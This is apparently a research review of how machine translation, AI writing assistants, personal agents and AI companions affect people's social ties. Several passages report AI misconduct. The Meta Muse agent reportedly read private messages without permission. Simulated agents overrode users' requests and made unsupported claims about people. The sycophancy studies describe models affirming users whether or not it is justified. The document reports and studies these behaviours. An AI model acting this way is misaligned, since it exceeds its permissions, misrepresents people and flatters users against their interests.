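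Language was not the only barrier on RedNote. *Rejection or Inclusion in the Emotion-Identity Dynamics of TikTok Refugees on RedNote* (2025) reports that Chinese users first responded with curiosity and openness, but that history and geopolitics later affected the tone. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) makes a similar point about online meetings between groups in general. Direct contact improves attitudes more than indirect methods do, but it requires a shared language, and even people who have one may be anxious about how the other group will judge them.

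Researchers could test the effect on ties with the kind of data Mendelsohn and colleagues used, by counting pairs of users with no common language who mention each other in several different months, before and after March 2026. Finding a comparison group would be harder. X launched the feature almost everywhere within about two weeks, which is too short a gap to compare early countries with late ones, and users who switch it off are unlikely to be typical. *Does automatic translation reshape political attitudes* proposes to treat the launch as a natural experiment, but its outcome is political views, not whom people talk to.

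### Errors and missing languages

Unlike the flawless translator imagined earlier, real tools make errors, which affect the three kinds of contact differently. A shopper needs one well-translated title, while two friends need a long run of well-translated messages. Suppose each message has a 90% chance of coming through acceptably, the rate eBay achieved for titles, and errors are independent. The chance that ten messages in a row all come through is 35%. That chance falls to 14% if the accuracy rate is 82%, as eBay's was earlier, and rises to 82% if the accuracy rate is 98%. A small improvement in accuracy could therefore matter more for a friendship than for a purchase.

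But friends can also repair a misunderstanding. If the Polish driver's message makes no sense, the bookkeeper can ask what he meant. Readers of a viral post rarely ask, and Unseen Japan points out that on X they may not realize they are reading a translation. In October 2026, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted about meeting Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, but the English version named Sheikh Hasina, who was ousted in 2024. Akazawa feared that Bangladeshis would think he did not know who governed their country. Wrong names appeared in translations of two more of his posts, according to *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026).

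Errors of tone are harder to correct than a wrong name, because neither side may notice them. The bookkeeper can write the informal *je* to a driver she hardly knows, but a Polish translation that calls him *ty* instead of *pan* may sound rude. Japanese writers often leave out the subject of a sentence, so the software has to supply one. "Finally did it" could be a boast or a complaint about somebody else. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026) found that RedNote's translation helped people follow a conversation but struggled with jokes, memes and metaphors. People can do business without jokes, but it is difficult to make friends that way. If translation handles practical messages best, it will tend to build practical ties, like the one between the bookkeeper and the driver.

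He's own study examined how users received RedNote's translation feature at launch, using 6,723 comments under 11 posts in which the company promoted it. Two language models sorted the comments, and He kept the 4,519 on which they agreed. Of the 3,045 that expressed an opinion, 78% were positive and 18% negative. These figures do not measure contact between speakers of different languages. They are also probably more favourable than those for users in general, because the commenters had chosen to respond to an advertisement in its first ten days.

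Opinions on translating posts and comments were 80.5% positive, but opinions on translating direct messages were only 58.3% positive, the lowest share among the four uses in the study. Two strangers would be most likely to become friends through direct messages. However, only 144 opinions concerned them, and He attributes the lower share partly to the design, which made users press and hold a message before the option to translate it appeared.

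He also found that people testing the feature often typed greetings, single words, internet abbreviations, Morse code or strings of numbers, and were delighted when it decoded "73 76 79 86 69 89 79 85" as "I LOVE YOU". Few tried a long everyday sentence. People who write a code can tell whether the software decoded it correctly, but someone who speaks no English can't check an English translation. He worries that success with puzzles will lead people to trust the software with conversations. Even people who know some of the language may defer to it. He cites a study in which language learners trusted mistranslated subtitles over their own understanding. Learners who do this may stop relying on skills that were already good enough for a conversation.

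Speakers of smaller languages have a more basic problem, which is that automatic translation may not cover their language. Outlook Business' *X Launches Auto Post Translation Feature* lists 21 languages that X translates automatically, including English, Hindi, Malayalam and Thai but not Dutch or Polish. The list may be incomplete, since PiunikaWeb reported that the feature covers posts in any language. Even if it does, the translations may not be equally good, and people will find it easiest to form ties where the translation works well.

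Uneven translation quality could leave some groups worse off even as language segregation falls overall. Suppose a Dutch speaker in Antwerp has ten contacts, of whom eight speak Dutch, one speaks French and one is a neighbour whose first language is Tamazight, spoken in Morocco. Translation works well for French and badly for Tamazight. If she has time for only ten people, she might end up with seven Dutch-speaking contacts and three French-speaking ones. The share of her contacts from other language groups would rise from 20% to 30%, but the neighbour would lose a contact. To detect this, researchers would have to report results for each language separately.

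People who speak both Dutch and Tamazight would then matter more than before, because software could not replace them. Little of the evidence on multilingual users applies to them. Mendelsohn and colleagues left out speakers of minority languages such as Basque, as well as highly multilingual countries such as Switzerland. Their estimates therefore come mostly from widely used national languages, where translation software tends to work best.

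## Assistants that draft and send messages

A writing assistant can supply the words of a message, and sometimes the idea of writing at all, whereas a translation tool passes on something a person has already written. The bookkeeper in Antwerp might tap a suggested "Sounds good!", ask for a politer version of her own email, or send her cousin an apology she did not compose. Since late 2026 she could also use an agent that proposes messages before she has thought of them. Two people stay in contact in all these cases, but the effect on their tie depends on whether the help leaves them more or less willing to write again. Most studies don't measure this willingness, but rather the tone of a conversation or what people think of each other at the end of it.

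### Suggested replies

Smart replies are short answers that an email or messaging program suggests for each incoming message. By 2017 they made up 12% of the messages sent through Gmail, or about 6.7 billion emails a day, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 219 pairs of online workers to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app for about seven minutes. They randomly gave each person Google's smart replies or none, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

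People who had the suggestions sent messages faster, and 14% of all messages were smart replies. The researchers used random assignment to separate the effect of smart replies from differences between the people who use them. When partners used more smart replies, people rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

After the conversation, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them. The more people suspected it, the less cooperative and more dominant they found their partner, and the less close they felt. But actual use explained only about 5% of the variation in suspicion (a correlation of 0.22), so some people got worse ratings for smart replies they had never sent. The link between suspicion and worse ratings is also only a correlation, so people may have suspected that a machine wrote the messages because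 they found their partner cold.

It is less clear whether smart replies make people's own language warmer. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations were more negative with negative suggestions than with positive suggestions or Google's, but Google's suggestions did not make them significantly more positive than having no suggestions. When the researchers excluded the suggested messages, the conversations barely differed. In the first experiment, by contrast, people whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positively themselves. Neither experiment recorded whether participants wanted to talk to their partners again.

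### Rewriting and full drafts

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* describes an earlier experiment in which a language model suggested ways for people discussing politics to rephrase their messages. The suggestions restated or validated the other person's point, or made the message more polite. The people who received these messages rated the conversation more highly, although participants' policy views did not shift systematically. The result is promising for contact across party lines, but the researchers chose the pairs, so it doesn't show whether people would have sought each other out.

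When an assistant drafts the whole message, the sender may contribute only the decision to send it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, concludes that people see less effort and authenticity in messages they believe involved AI, especially emotional ones. It attributes this mainly to the sense that the sender has outsourced the effort, and less to AI itself.

A thoughtful note is better evidence of gratitude when it takes effort to write. Suppose the bookkeeper gives presents to many cousins, and half of them are grateful. If 80% of the grateful cousins and 20% of the others write a thoughtful note, a cousin who writes one has an 80% chance of being grateful. If an assistant makes notes so easy that 60% of the ungrateful cousins send one too, that chance falls to 57%. This also hurts cousins who write their own notes, because she can't tell which notes are theirs.

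*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a similar idea. Participants read a message in which a man called John thanked someone, apologised, bragged or blamed someone else. Some participants saw the message labelled as partly written with AI's help. The researchers found that people treat labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Weaker evidence should hurt a sender only when the message would have reflected well on him, so the researchers predicted that the label would make John seem less warm when he gave thanks or apologised, but not when he bragged or blamed someone.

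People who use AI for advice on what to say can be much more forgiving of others who do the same. Most of those interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One, Kelly, nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked an AI how to communicate with her. A few interviewees called such use insincere or a shortcut, although they had used AI for the same purpose. The interviewees are probably more tolerant than most people because all of them used these tools. But Kelly's reaction also fits the explanation about effort, because asking the AI showed that her mother had spent time thinking about her.

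Expectations also depend on the relationship. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research finding that users of AI writing tools consider them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people close to them. A driver may not care who phrased a bookkeeper's delivery notice, but he might if he had begun to think of the bookkeeper as a friend. If people follow this norm, assistants will mostly write to colleagues, clients and acquaintances, and will therefore handle many of the weak ties most likely to connect separate groups.

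None of these studies shows that a tie ended because of a suspicious message. A cousin can judge the bookkeeper by years of other evidence, but a new acquaintance has only a few messages. The penalty could do more to prevent new ties than to end old ones. Whether it is greater for ties across groups is an open question.

### A chat room that people could leave

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, by Huq, Claggett and Shirado, appears to report the only experiment on writing assistants that measured who talked to whom. It involved 711 US residents in 80 online sessions of six to fifteen people. Participants first gave their views on seven political issues, such as gun control and immigration, on a seven-point scale. For each session, the researchers then picked the issue on which opinions were most evenly spread.

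Participants discussed the issue in chat rooms of three or four people. There were four rounds of three minutes each, and after every round people could stay, move to another room or open a new one. Everyone in a session had the same kind of help:

- **No assistance.** People wrote their own messages.
- **Individual assistance.** OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own stance. Its instructions were to reinforce that stance, "even if it is divisive", and not to seek compromise.
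- **Relational assistance.** The same model also received the stances of the others in the room. Its instructions were to acknowledge their points, find common ground and be cooperative, while staying consistent with the participant's own view.
- **Written instruction.** There were no AI suggestions. A line on the screen gave people much the same advice that the model received under relational assistance, and they had to put it into words themselves.

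In the two AI conditions, people saw a new suggested message whenever someone posted in the room, and they could send, edit or ignore it. On immigration, for example, individual assistance helped an opponent of stricter rules dismiss "fear-driven narratives". When most of the room disagreed with that person, relational assistance suggested a message that put children's safety first and then said that migrants could enrich the community.

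The researchers counted two people as connected if they shared a room, and measured segregation by assortativity. Because opinions lie on a scale, they used a version that correlates the stances of connected people. The table shows how each outcome changed per round.

| Condition | People | Messages written by AI | Assortativity | Distance between rooms' opinions | Conversation partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
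| No assistance | 187 | 0% | +0.017 | +0.11 | +0.36 |
| Individual assistance | 182 | 45% | +0.007 | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Relational assistance | 188 | 37% | −0.039 | +0.05 | +0.33 |
| Written instruction | 154 | 0% | +0.001 | – | – |

Relational assistance lowered assortativity by 0.056 per round compared with no assistance (b = −0.056, p = .004), or by about 0.22 over the four chances to move (confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.38). This is a large change for twelve minutes of conversation. Individual assistance had no detectable effect on assortativity (p = .608), but opinions in different rooms moved apart almost three times as fast as without assistance (p = .004).

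Individual assistance also gave people more conversation partners, even as the rooms drew further apart. People sent up to 38% more messages than they did without help, compared with up to 20% more under relational assistance, so a company that counted only messages and contacts would have preferred individual assistance.

As in the network of eight, random mixing in such small sessions does not give exactly zero. With nine people in rooms of equal size, the average would be about −0.13. This affects all the conditions in much the same way, so they can still be compared.

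The written instruction had no detectable effect on segregation, and relational assistance reduced assortativity significantly more than the instruction did (p = .002). People who saw the instruction wrote slightly more positively than people without assistance, but the AI suggestions raised positivity much further. People may have agreed with the advice but found it hard to follow in the middle of an argument. The AI also saved its users effort, adapted to the conversation and helped them send more messages, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the instruction and the other conditions. They ran the main experiment in July and August 2025 and added the instruction sessions in May 2026, so differences between the participants or in the political climate could have affected the comparison.

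### From tone to who stays

Huq and colleagues propose a loop in which friendlier suggestions make the conversation more positive, people with different views then stay together, and the AI takes the new mix of opinions into account in its next suggestions.

The evidence for the first step is good, because it comes directly from the random assignment. Messages were clearly more positive under relational assistance, including those people wrote without using a suggestion. A minority could set the tone for a room, since heavier users of the suggestions sent more messages. About a quarter of the participants with relational assistance never used a suggestion. Across both AI conditions, people sent 96% of the suggestions they adopted word for word.

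Few people changed their opinion, so rooms became more or less diverse mainly because people moved between them. About a third of participants moved after each round, and AI assistance did not change how often they moved. It must therefore have changed who moved or where they went.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of relational assistance. The researchers predicted how diverse each room would be in the next round from the number and tone of its messages. The combination of many messages and a positive tone predicted greater diversity (p = .043), but by their estimates, a more positive tone went with more diversity only in rooms that exchanged more than about 30 messages in three minutes. The average was closer to 16, and at that level a more positive tone went with slightly less diversity. A separate analysis of whole sessions fits the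 explanation better, because neither kind of assistance had a significant effect on assortativity once the analysis included the number and tone of messages.

Without assistance, people wrote less positively the further their views were from those of the others in the room. Relational assistance almost eliminated this decline, which may have helped mixed rooms last. But the estimated effect of individual assistance was nearly as large (0.021, compared with 0.026), though not statistically significant. A steady supply of ready-made messages may have been enough to keep people civil, whether or not the AI took the others' views into account.

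There are good reasons not to generalise from these chat rooms to friendships. The participants were anonymous strangers who could leave a room without consequences, and the study lasted about half an hour. Ties also form through repeated contact, which is far more than three minutes in a shared room. The bookkeeper can't leave her sister or her department so easily, and if she is unhappy with them, she may stay and say less. The researchers also expect people in families and workplaces to react in ways other than leaving.

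Individual assistance was also unusually combative for a personal assistant. Huq and colleagues say it resembles common forms of personalization, which serve the user's preferences without considering social context. Yet few people who ask for help with an email want it to be divisive. An ordinary assistant that ignored the recipient's views but stayed polite might not have widened the distance between rooms. This objection does not affect the main result, which compares relational assistance with no assistance.

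Because everyone in a session had the same assistant, the experiment captures some spillover that a trial of scattered individuals would miss. Its results apply less well to a town where only some people have one. Relational assistance also requires information about what other people think. Participants in the experiment had stated their views in a survey, but a commercial assistant would have to ask the user's contacts or infer their views from old messages.

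### Agents that write first

A personal agent can initiate messages as well as write them. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), the company describes a Dot as "an extension of you" that looks for ways to help in the background. One early tester's Dot detected that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Dots also schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. They have since launched in the UK and the EU (TechRadar, *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*).

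Meta (2026) says that its agent, Muse, can send email, negotiate for its user and make unprompted suggestions. It can suggest a menu for a dinner party and remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Muse needs its user's approval for sensitive actions such as sending an email. This keeps a person involved, but users can approve a message quickly. Participants in the chat-room experiment also had to approve every suggestion, and they changed hardly any of those they sent.

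An assistant that drafts and sends messages could help people keep weak ties. Many acquaintances lose touch because neither gets round to writing, and a reminder that a former colleague has had a baby might prevent that. But the message may mean less to the colleague, because she can't tell whether the sender would have thought of her without a reminder.

Wang and colleagues explored such reactions in a design study with 24 people from an online degree programme, most of them in technical jobs. Twelve took part in workshops on how AI might support their social lives. The researchers then drew 15 storyboards of possible future systems and interviewed 18 people about them, including six from the workshops. The harms the study describes were therefore imagined by participants, who already wanted more social contact online.

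Several participants said they would be less likely to reply to a message if they realised AI had generated it, because they valued the time and thought behind a personal message. Others already considered automated messages normal. One participant suggested that users might become harsher if an AI softened their words and handled the consequences. Another noted that if an agent posted on his behalf, he would have to read the posts to know what his friends were talking about.

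Much of the study concerns people at the other end, who have no control over the AI and may not know about it. One participant did not want to spend an evening with friends wondering whether their AI was analysing him. Real products raise the same issue. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Muse may store details about users' friends and relatives. TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* reports that Muse read a writer's private messages without permission from the writer or the people who had sent them. If people respond by confiding less, their ties will weaken in Granovetter's sense, even if they write to each other just as often.

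Participants also saw benefits. Some wanted to hand over logistics to have more time for friends, and one said people love it when someone remembers their children's names. Others expected to adopt AI because everybody else would. A person who receives ten polished messages a day may need an assistant just to answer them. Eventually two people's assistants could be writing to each other, and one participant said that in that case "neither of them are really growing any closer to each other".

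### When everyone has an agent

The clearest evidence on agents that deal with each other comes from simulations. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. The study tested up to five AI models in 77 scenarios about a shared computing budget, a software release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. On average, teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

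The group orders most resemble ordinary social life. Agents for 4, 8 or 16 users arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

Many agents acted before reading their messages. In 94–99% of completed orders or bookings, the request had gone to the agent that completed the task, but that agent had seen the message before acting only 47–67% of the time. Agents honoured the request in 56–68% of cases when they had seen it, compared with 19–36% when they had not. Unread messages therefore explain a good part of the problem, but agents also ignored some requests they had seen.

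For every model tested, at least one agent overrode the request in at least 65% of team runs, for example by removing a dish the user wanted. In more than half of the runs with Anthropic's models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. An AI model identified these unsupported claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones. They also don't establish that the overrides or unsupported claims caused the worse results.

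Some of these failures seem fixable. The researchers reran failed group orders with a rule that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of the failed runs succeeded under this rule, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Giving everyone an agent therefore doesn't necessarily make a group worse off, but the people who set up the agents can't assume the agents will coordinate well by default.

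The users in these scenarios were simulated, so nobody could be offended. In real life, the bookkeeper might arrive at a restaurant to find that a colleague's agent had cancelled her vegetarian meal and told the others that she didn't mind. She might blame the software, which could protect her relationship with the colleague. *Human 2.0?* describes an experiment in which people blamed the AI when a conversation went badly. But if she didn't know an agent was involved, she would probably blame her colleague.

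Researchers know even less about whether ties last when agents on both sides write the messages. The chat-room experiment included a few AI-written messages in a row. If AI-written and self-written messages had followed each other at random under relational assistance, about one in seven messages would have been an AI suggestion that directly followed another. But participants still read the conversation and decided what to send, whereas two personal agents could exchange messages that neither person reads.

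The effect probably depends on what the agents write about and whom they contact. If they find a free evening and book a table, two old friends may meet more often. If they only exchange birthday greetings and news, the friends may feel less need to meet. The agents might also favour contacts who answer quickly, who could be people who already share the user's language or workplace, or they might remind users about contacts they have neglected. No published experiment seems to have tested which of these happens.

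Hohenstein and colleagues ran an experiment in which both people, one of them or neither could use smart replies, and the same design would suit the question. Researchers could assign agents in this way to pairs of acquaintances, including pairs who differ in language or politics. After a year, they could remove the agents and see which pairs still got in touch.

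## AI companions and time spent with other people

Unlike a personal agent that writes to a user's friends, an AI companion doesn't put the user in touch with anyone else. Its effect on her relationships depends on how the conversations change the rest of her week. After telling the companion about her day, she might skip a call to her sister because she has already told the story once, which would be displacement. Or she might work out what she wants to say, feel calmer and make the call. Researchers call this opposite effect stimulation, in which practice or encouragement from an AI makes human contact easier.

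### Hours and ties

Fréget and colleagues' plan for their French trial describes two possible effects. Under "complement", AI conversations help people cope with their emotions, so people should eat fewer meals alone, meet friends and relatives more often and be more likely to have someone they can rely on. Under "substitution", AI becomes a comfortable alternative to company, and all three outcomes should move the other way. The plan also mentions that, regardless of how people spend their time, a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel could reinforce the grievance and make reconciliation less likely.

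Both effects can occur in the same person. Suppose someone spends $c$ hours a week with a companion. A share $\delta$ of those hours would otherwise have gone to people, and each hour with the companion leads to $\sigma$ extra hours with people. Then

$$\text{change in weekly hours with people} = (\sigma - \delta)\,c$$

If the bookkeeper spends five hours a week with an AI companion and would have spent 30% of that time with people, she loses an hour and a half with people each week. If the companion also gives her the confidence to join a choir that meets for two hours a week, she gains half an hour overall. If the companion only replaces television, $\delta$ is zero and she loses no time with people.

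The number of hours lost is a poor guide to the number of ties lost. Suppose a bookkeeper's use of an AI companion takes an hour and a half a week from her time with other people, or 78 hours a year. If all of it came from the six hours a week she spends with her sister, the two would remain close. But if she has three acquaintances and sees each of them for two hours a month, giving up all three would free up only 72 hours a year and end three ties. Displacement therefore predicts less time with people, but it predicts tie loss only if the lost time was needed to maintain particular ties, and segregation only if those ties were disproportionately cross-group.

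### From one conversation to four weeks

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues first released as a working paper in 2024. In one experiment, a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than the other activities tested. A week-long study also found reductions, but it measured how lonely people felt in the moment. This is good evidence that companions can make people feel better on the day they use them, but it doesn't show whether months of use change how much time they spend with other people.

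In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. At the end, they measured loneliness and how much people socialized with family and friends.

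The assigned version of ChatGPT made little difference. Among people who spent the same amount of time with it, those assigned either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03), and those assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03). Even these differences are doubtful, because people with a voice spent more time with ChatGPT than people who typed, so the groups are no longer fully random after adjusting for time.

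The amount of use mattered more. Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely they were and how much they socialized at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose friends were away that month might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also gone out less.

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, which is too little to replace much time with friends. If ChatGPT did cause people to socialize less, it probably did so by changing what they wanted to do with the rest of their time. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused these changes, since the trial had no comparison group without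 a chatbot.

In a two-week study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, about 300 first-year students each messaged a supportive chatbot, texted another first-year student chosen at random, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a student and by around 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept the journal, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

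UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that texting with a stranger eased students' loneliness more than using a chatbot did, even though the chatbot's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Students were also in a less negative mood after using the chatbot than after writing in a journal. When the study ended, the students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine, and a third of them had exchanged contact details, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

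Those exchanges are the closest that any of these experiments came to recording new ties. They may also have crossed social groups more often than students' friendships usually do, because the researchers picked partners at random. If a quarter of a year group came from abroad, 37.5% of random pairs would include one local and one foreign student. The chatbot could not introduce students to anyone. However, few lonely students have a researcher to find them a partner, so the experiment supports having universities arrange introductions more than it measures what students lose by downloading a companion. The partners had also met briefly before they began texting, and most of the students were not very lonely at the start.

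The French trial came closer to measuring displacement because its control group carried on with life as usual. Participants in the other group chose their own AI tool and generally found the conversations pleasant. But Fréget and colleagues report that, besides feeling lonelier and eating more dinners alone, these participants ended the 28 days less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov. These results fit the view that AI companions replace time with other people better than the view that they complement it.

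These effects could have been small. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. If the standard deviation for dinners eaten alone were 2.5 a week, that difference would mean one extra solitary dinner every six or seven weeks. A change of that size would matter little to most individuals, though it could add up across a country. It would probably be too small to end many ties within a month.

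Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person a little less inclined to go out or call somebody. This could explain why a short daily conversation reduces time with others by more than the length of the conversation. But the trial did not collect the conversations, so its data can't show whether people were brooding in them.

### Why the results seem to conflict

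| Study | Length | Compared with | Loneliness | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Up to a week | Other activities, including interacting with a person | Lower at the time | – |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Higher among heavier users | Less among heavier users |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | About 2% lower, as with the journal | A third of those with human partners exchanged contact details |
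| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher | More dinners alone |

The studies compared chatbots with different alternatives. Talking to an AI companion can be better than most ways of spending half an hour alone, but worse over a month than an ordinary social life that includes dinners with friends. A chatbot can also match a person for one conversation but not over two weeks, because two people can become friends in that time and start meeting without being asked to.

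The studies also measured loneliness at different times. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 50 out of 100 on a typical evening. Each conversation with a companion lowers it by 7 points for an hour, but over a month she sees less of her friends and her typical rating rises to 52. Researchers would correctly find a 7-point fall if they asked her before and after each conversation, and a 2-point rise if they asked her at the start and end of the month. If she judges the companion by how she feels when she closes the app, she will probably keep using it.

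The results of Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the French ones, since students who used the chatbot did no worse than those who kept a journal. The size of the studies may explain this. With $n$ people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. For the 4,000 per group that the French researchers planned, this gives 0.06, as in their plan. For about 100 students per group it gives 0.4, or somewhat less if the analysis adjusts for how lonely each student was at the start. Li and colleagues could therefore easily have missed harm that the French trial was able to detect.

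The topic of conversation may also matter. The French participants had to discuss personal matters every day, and in the trial by Fang and colleagues, personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness. Someone who chats with a companion about football might do better, but the French trial did not test this. It also included many people who would never have chosen to confide in a machine.

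### Following users for a year

Even four weeks is a short time for a friendship to lapse, so longer studies are valuable, although their researchers could not assign anyone to use a companion. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether changes in social chatbot use came before changes in loneliness or after them.

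The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. Chatbots may affect a passing feeling more than a person's sense of belonging, or a stable measure may change too little in a year to show a small effect. Both measures track feelings, and a person could feel just as connected after losing touch with several acquaintances.

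Whether chatbot use or loneliness came first is useful evidence about cause, but a third event can cause both. If a man's marriage breaks down in March, he might start talking to a chatbot in April and feel most isolated in June. His chatbot use would predict his loneliness without having caused it.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. They surveyed 1,182 American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use tended to become more personal. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number whose own descriptions suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217.

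At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17). The same was true of people who used them more for companionship (−0.14) or confided in them more (−0.15). A coefficient of −0.17 is modest and, on its own, would mean that differences in chatbot use account for about 3% of the differences in time with people.

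In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, lower in-person contact accounts for roughly a third or less of the association between heavier use and lower well-being. For each of the three kinds of use, the part of the association that ran through in-person contact was about −0.02, while the rest was between −0.05 and −0.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact is the main explanation, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support. The rest of the association was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero.

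A larger problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether heavy users had reduced their time with other people over the year or had always seen fewer people. A woman who moved to a new city just before joining the study might use Character.AI heavily and see few people because of the move, but her responses would count as evidence of displacement in the model.

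The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being. The researchers corrected for this statistically using what they knew about everyone who dropped out, but the correction can't account for what they didn't know, such as whether a user had stopped responding after meeting someone.

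Random assignment would be the best way to establish cause over a longer period, but few people would agree to take up or give up a companion for a year. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without general-purpose assistants increased in-person contact, but their participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

### A companion that always agrees

An AI could also weaken ties by making people's friends seem less satisfying, even if people spent just as much time with them. Language models tend to be sycophantic, affirming what users think whether or not it is justified. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested how this affects close relationships in five studies with 3,075 people (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, 2026).

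In the longest study, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be about to do something unwise, because agreement is most likely to matter there.

People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI. The difference is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who used the sycophantic AI would be more satisfied about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, so the finding needs to be repeated.

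The explanation seems to lie in how people compared the AI with the people in their lives. Those with the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the gap was 0.13 points. People's sense of being understood by other humans did not measurably change. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by someone. But these results suggest that an agreeable chatbot can come close to making people feel understood, at least for three weeks.

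The time participants spent with others also did not differ detectably between the two groups (d = −0.03, where d is a difference in standard deviations), so agreement from the AI did not measurably reduce it. This comparison can't show whether talking to an AI displaces time with friends, because both groups talked to one equally often and would both have lost time if it does. With about 340 people per condition, the study could also have missed an effect as small as those the French trial was designed to find.

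A separate experiment with 592 people shows how talking to a sycophantic AI might lead to fewer conversations with other people. Each participant named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a personal situation with an AI, and then imagined raising it with that person. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative than when they were a romantic partner. Couples usually talk even when neither has a problem to discuss, but a friend in another town may hear from someone mainly when there is news. The experiment did not measure whether participants later talked to the person they had named.

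Companies could train their models to be less agreeable, but users may not like the change. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI as the one they most wanted to keep using. They were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice.

### Who has most to lose

If AI companions displaced one tie for each person, people with few ties would be affected most. Someone with twelve ties would still have eleven, but someone with two would lose half of them and be disconnected from everybody if the remaining friend moved away. Companions could therefore widen the relative gap between people with many ties and people with few.

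But an isolated person may also have less company to give up. In terms of the earlier formula, $\delta$ could be 0.3 for someone who turns down invitations to talk to a companion and close to zero for someone who receives none. The first would lose ties, while the second might feel less lonely without harming existing relationships. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, said such relief would not replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

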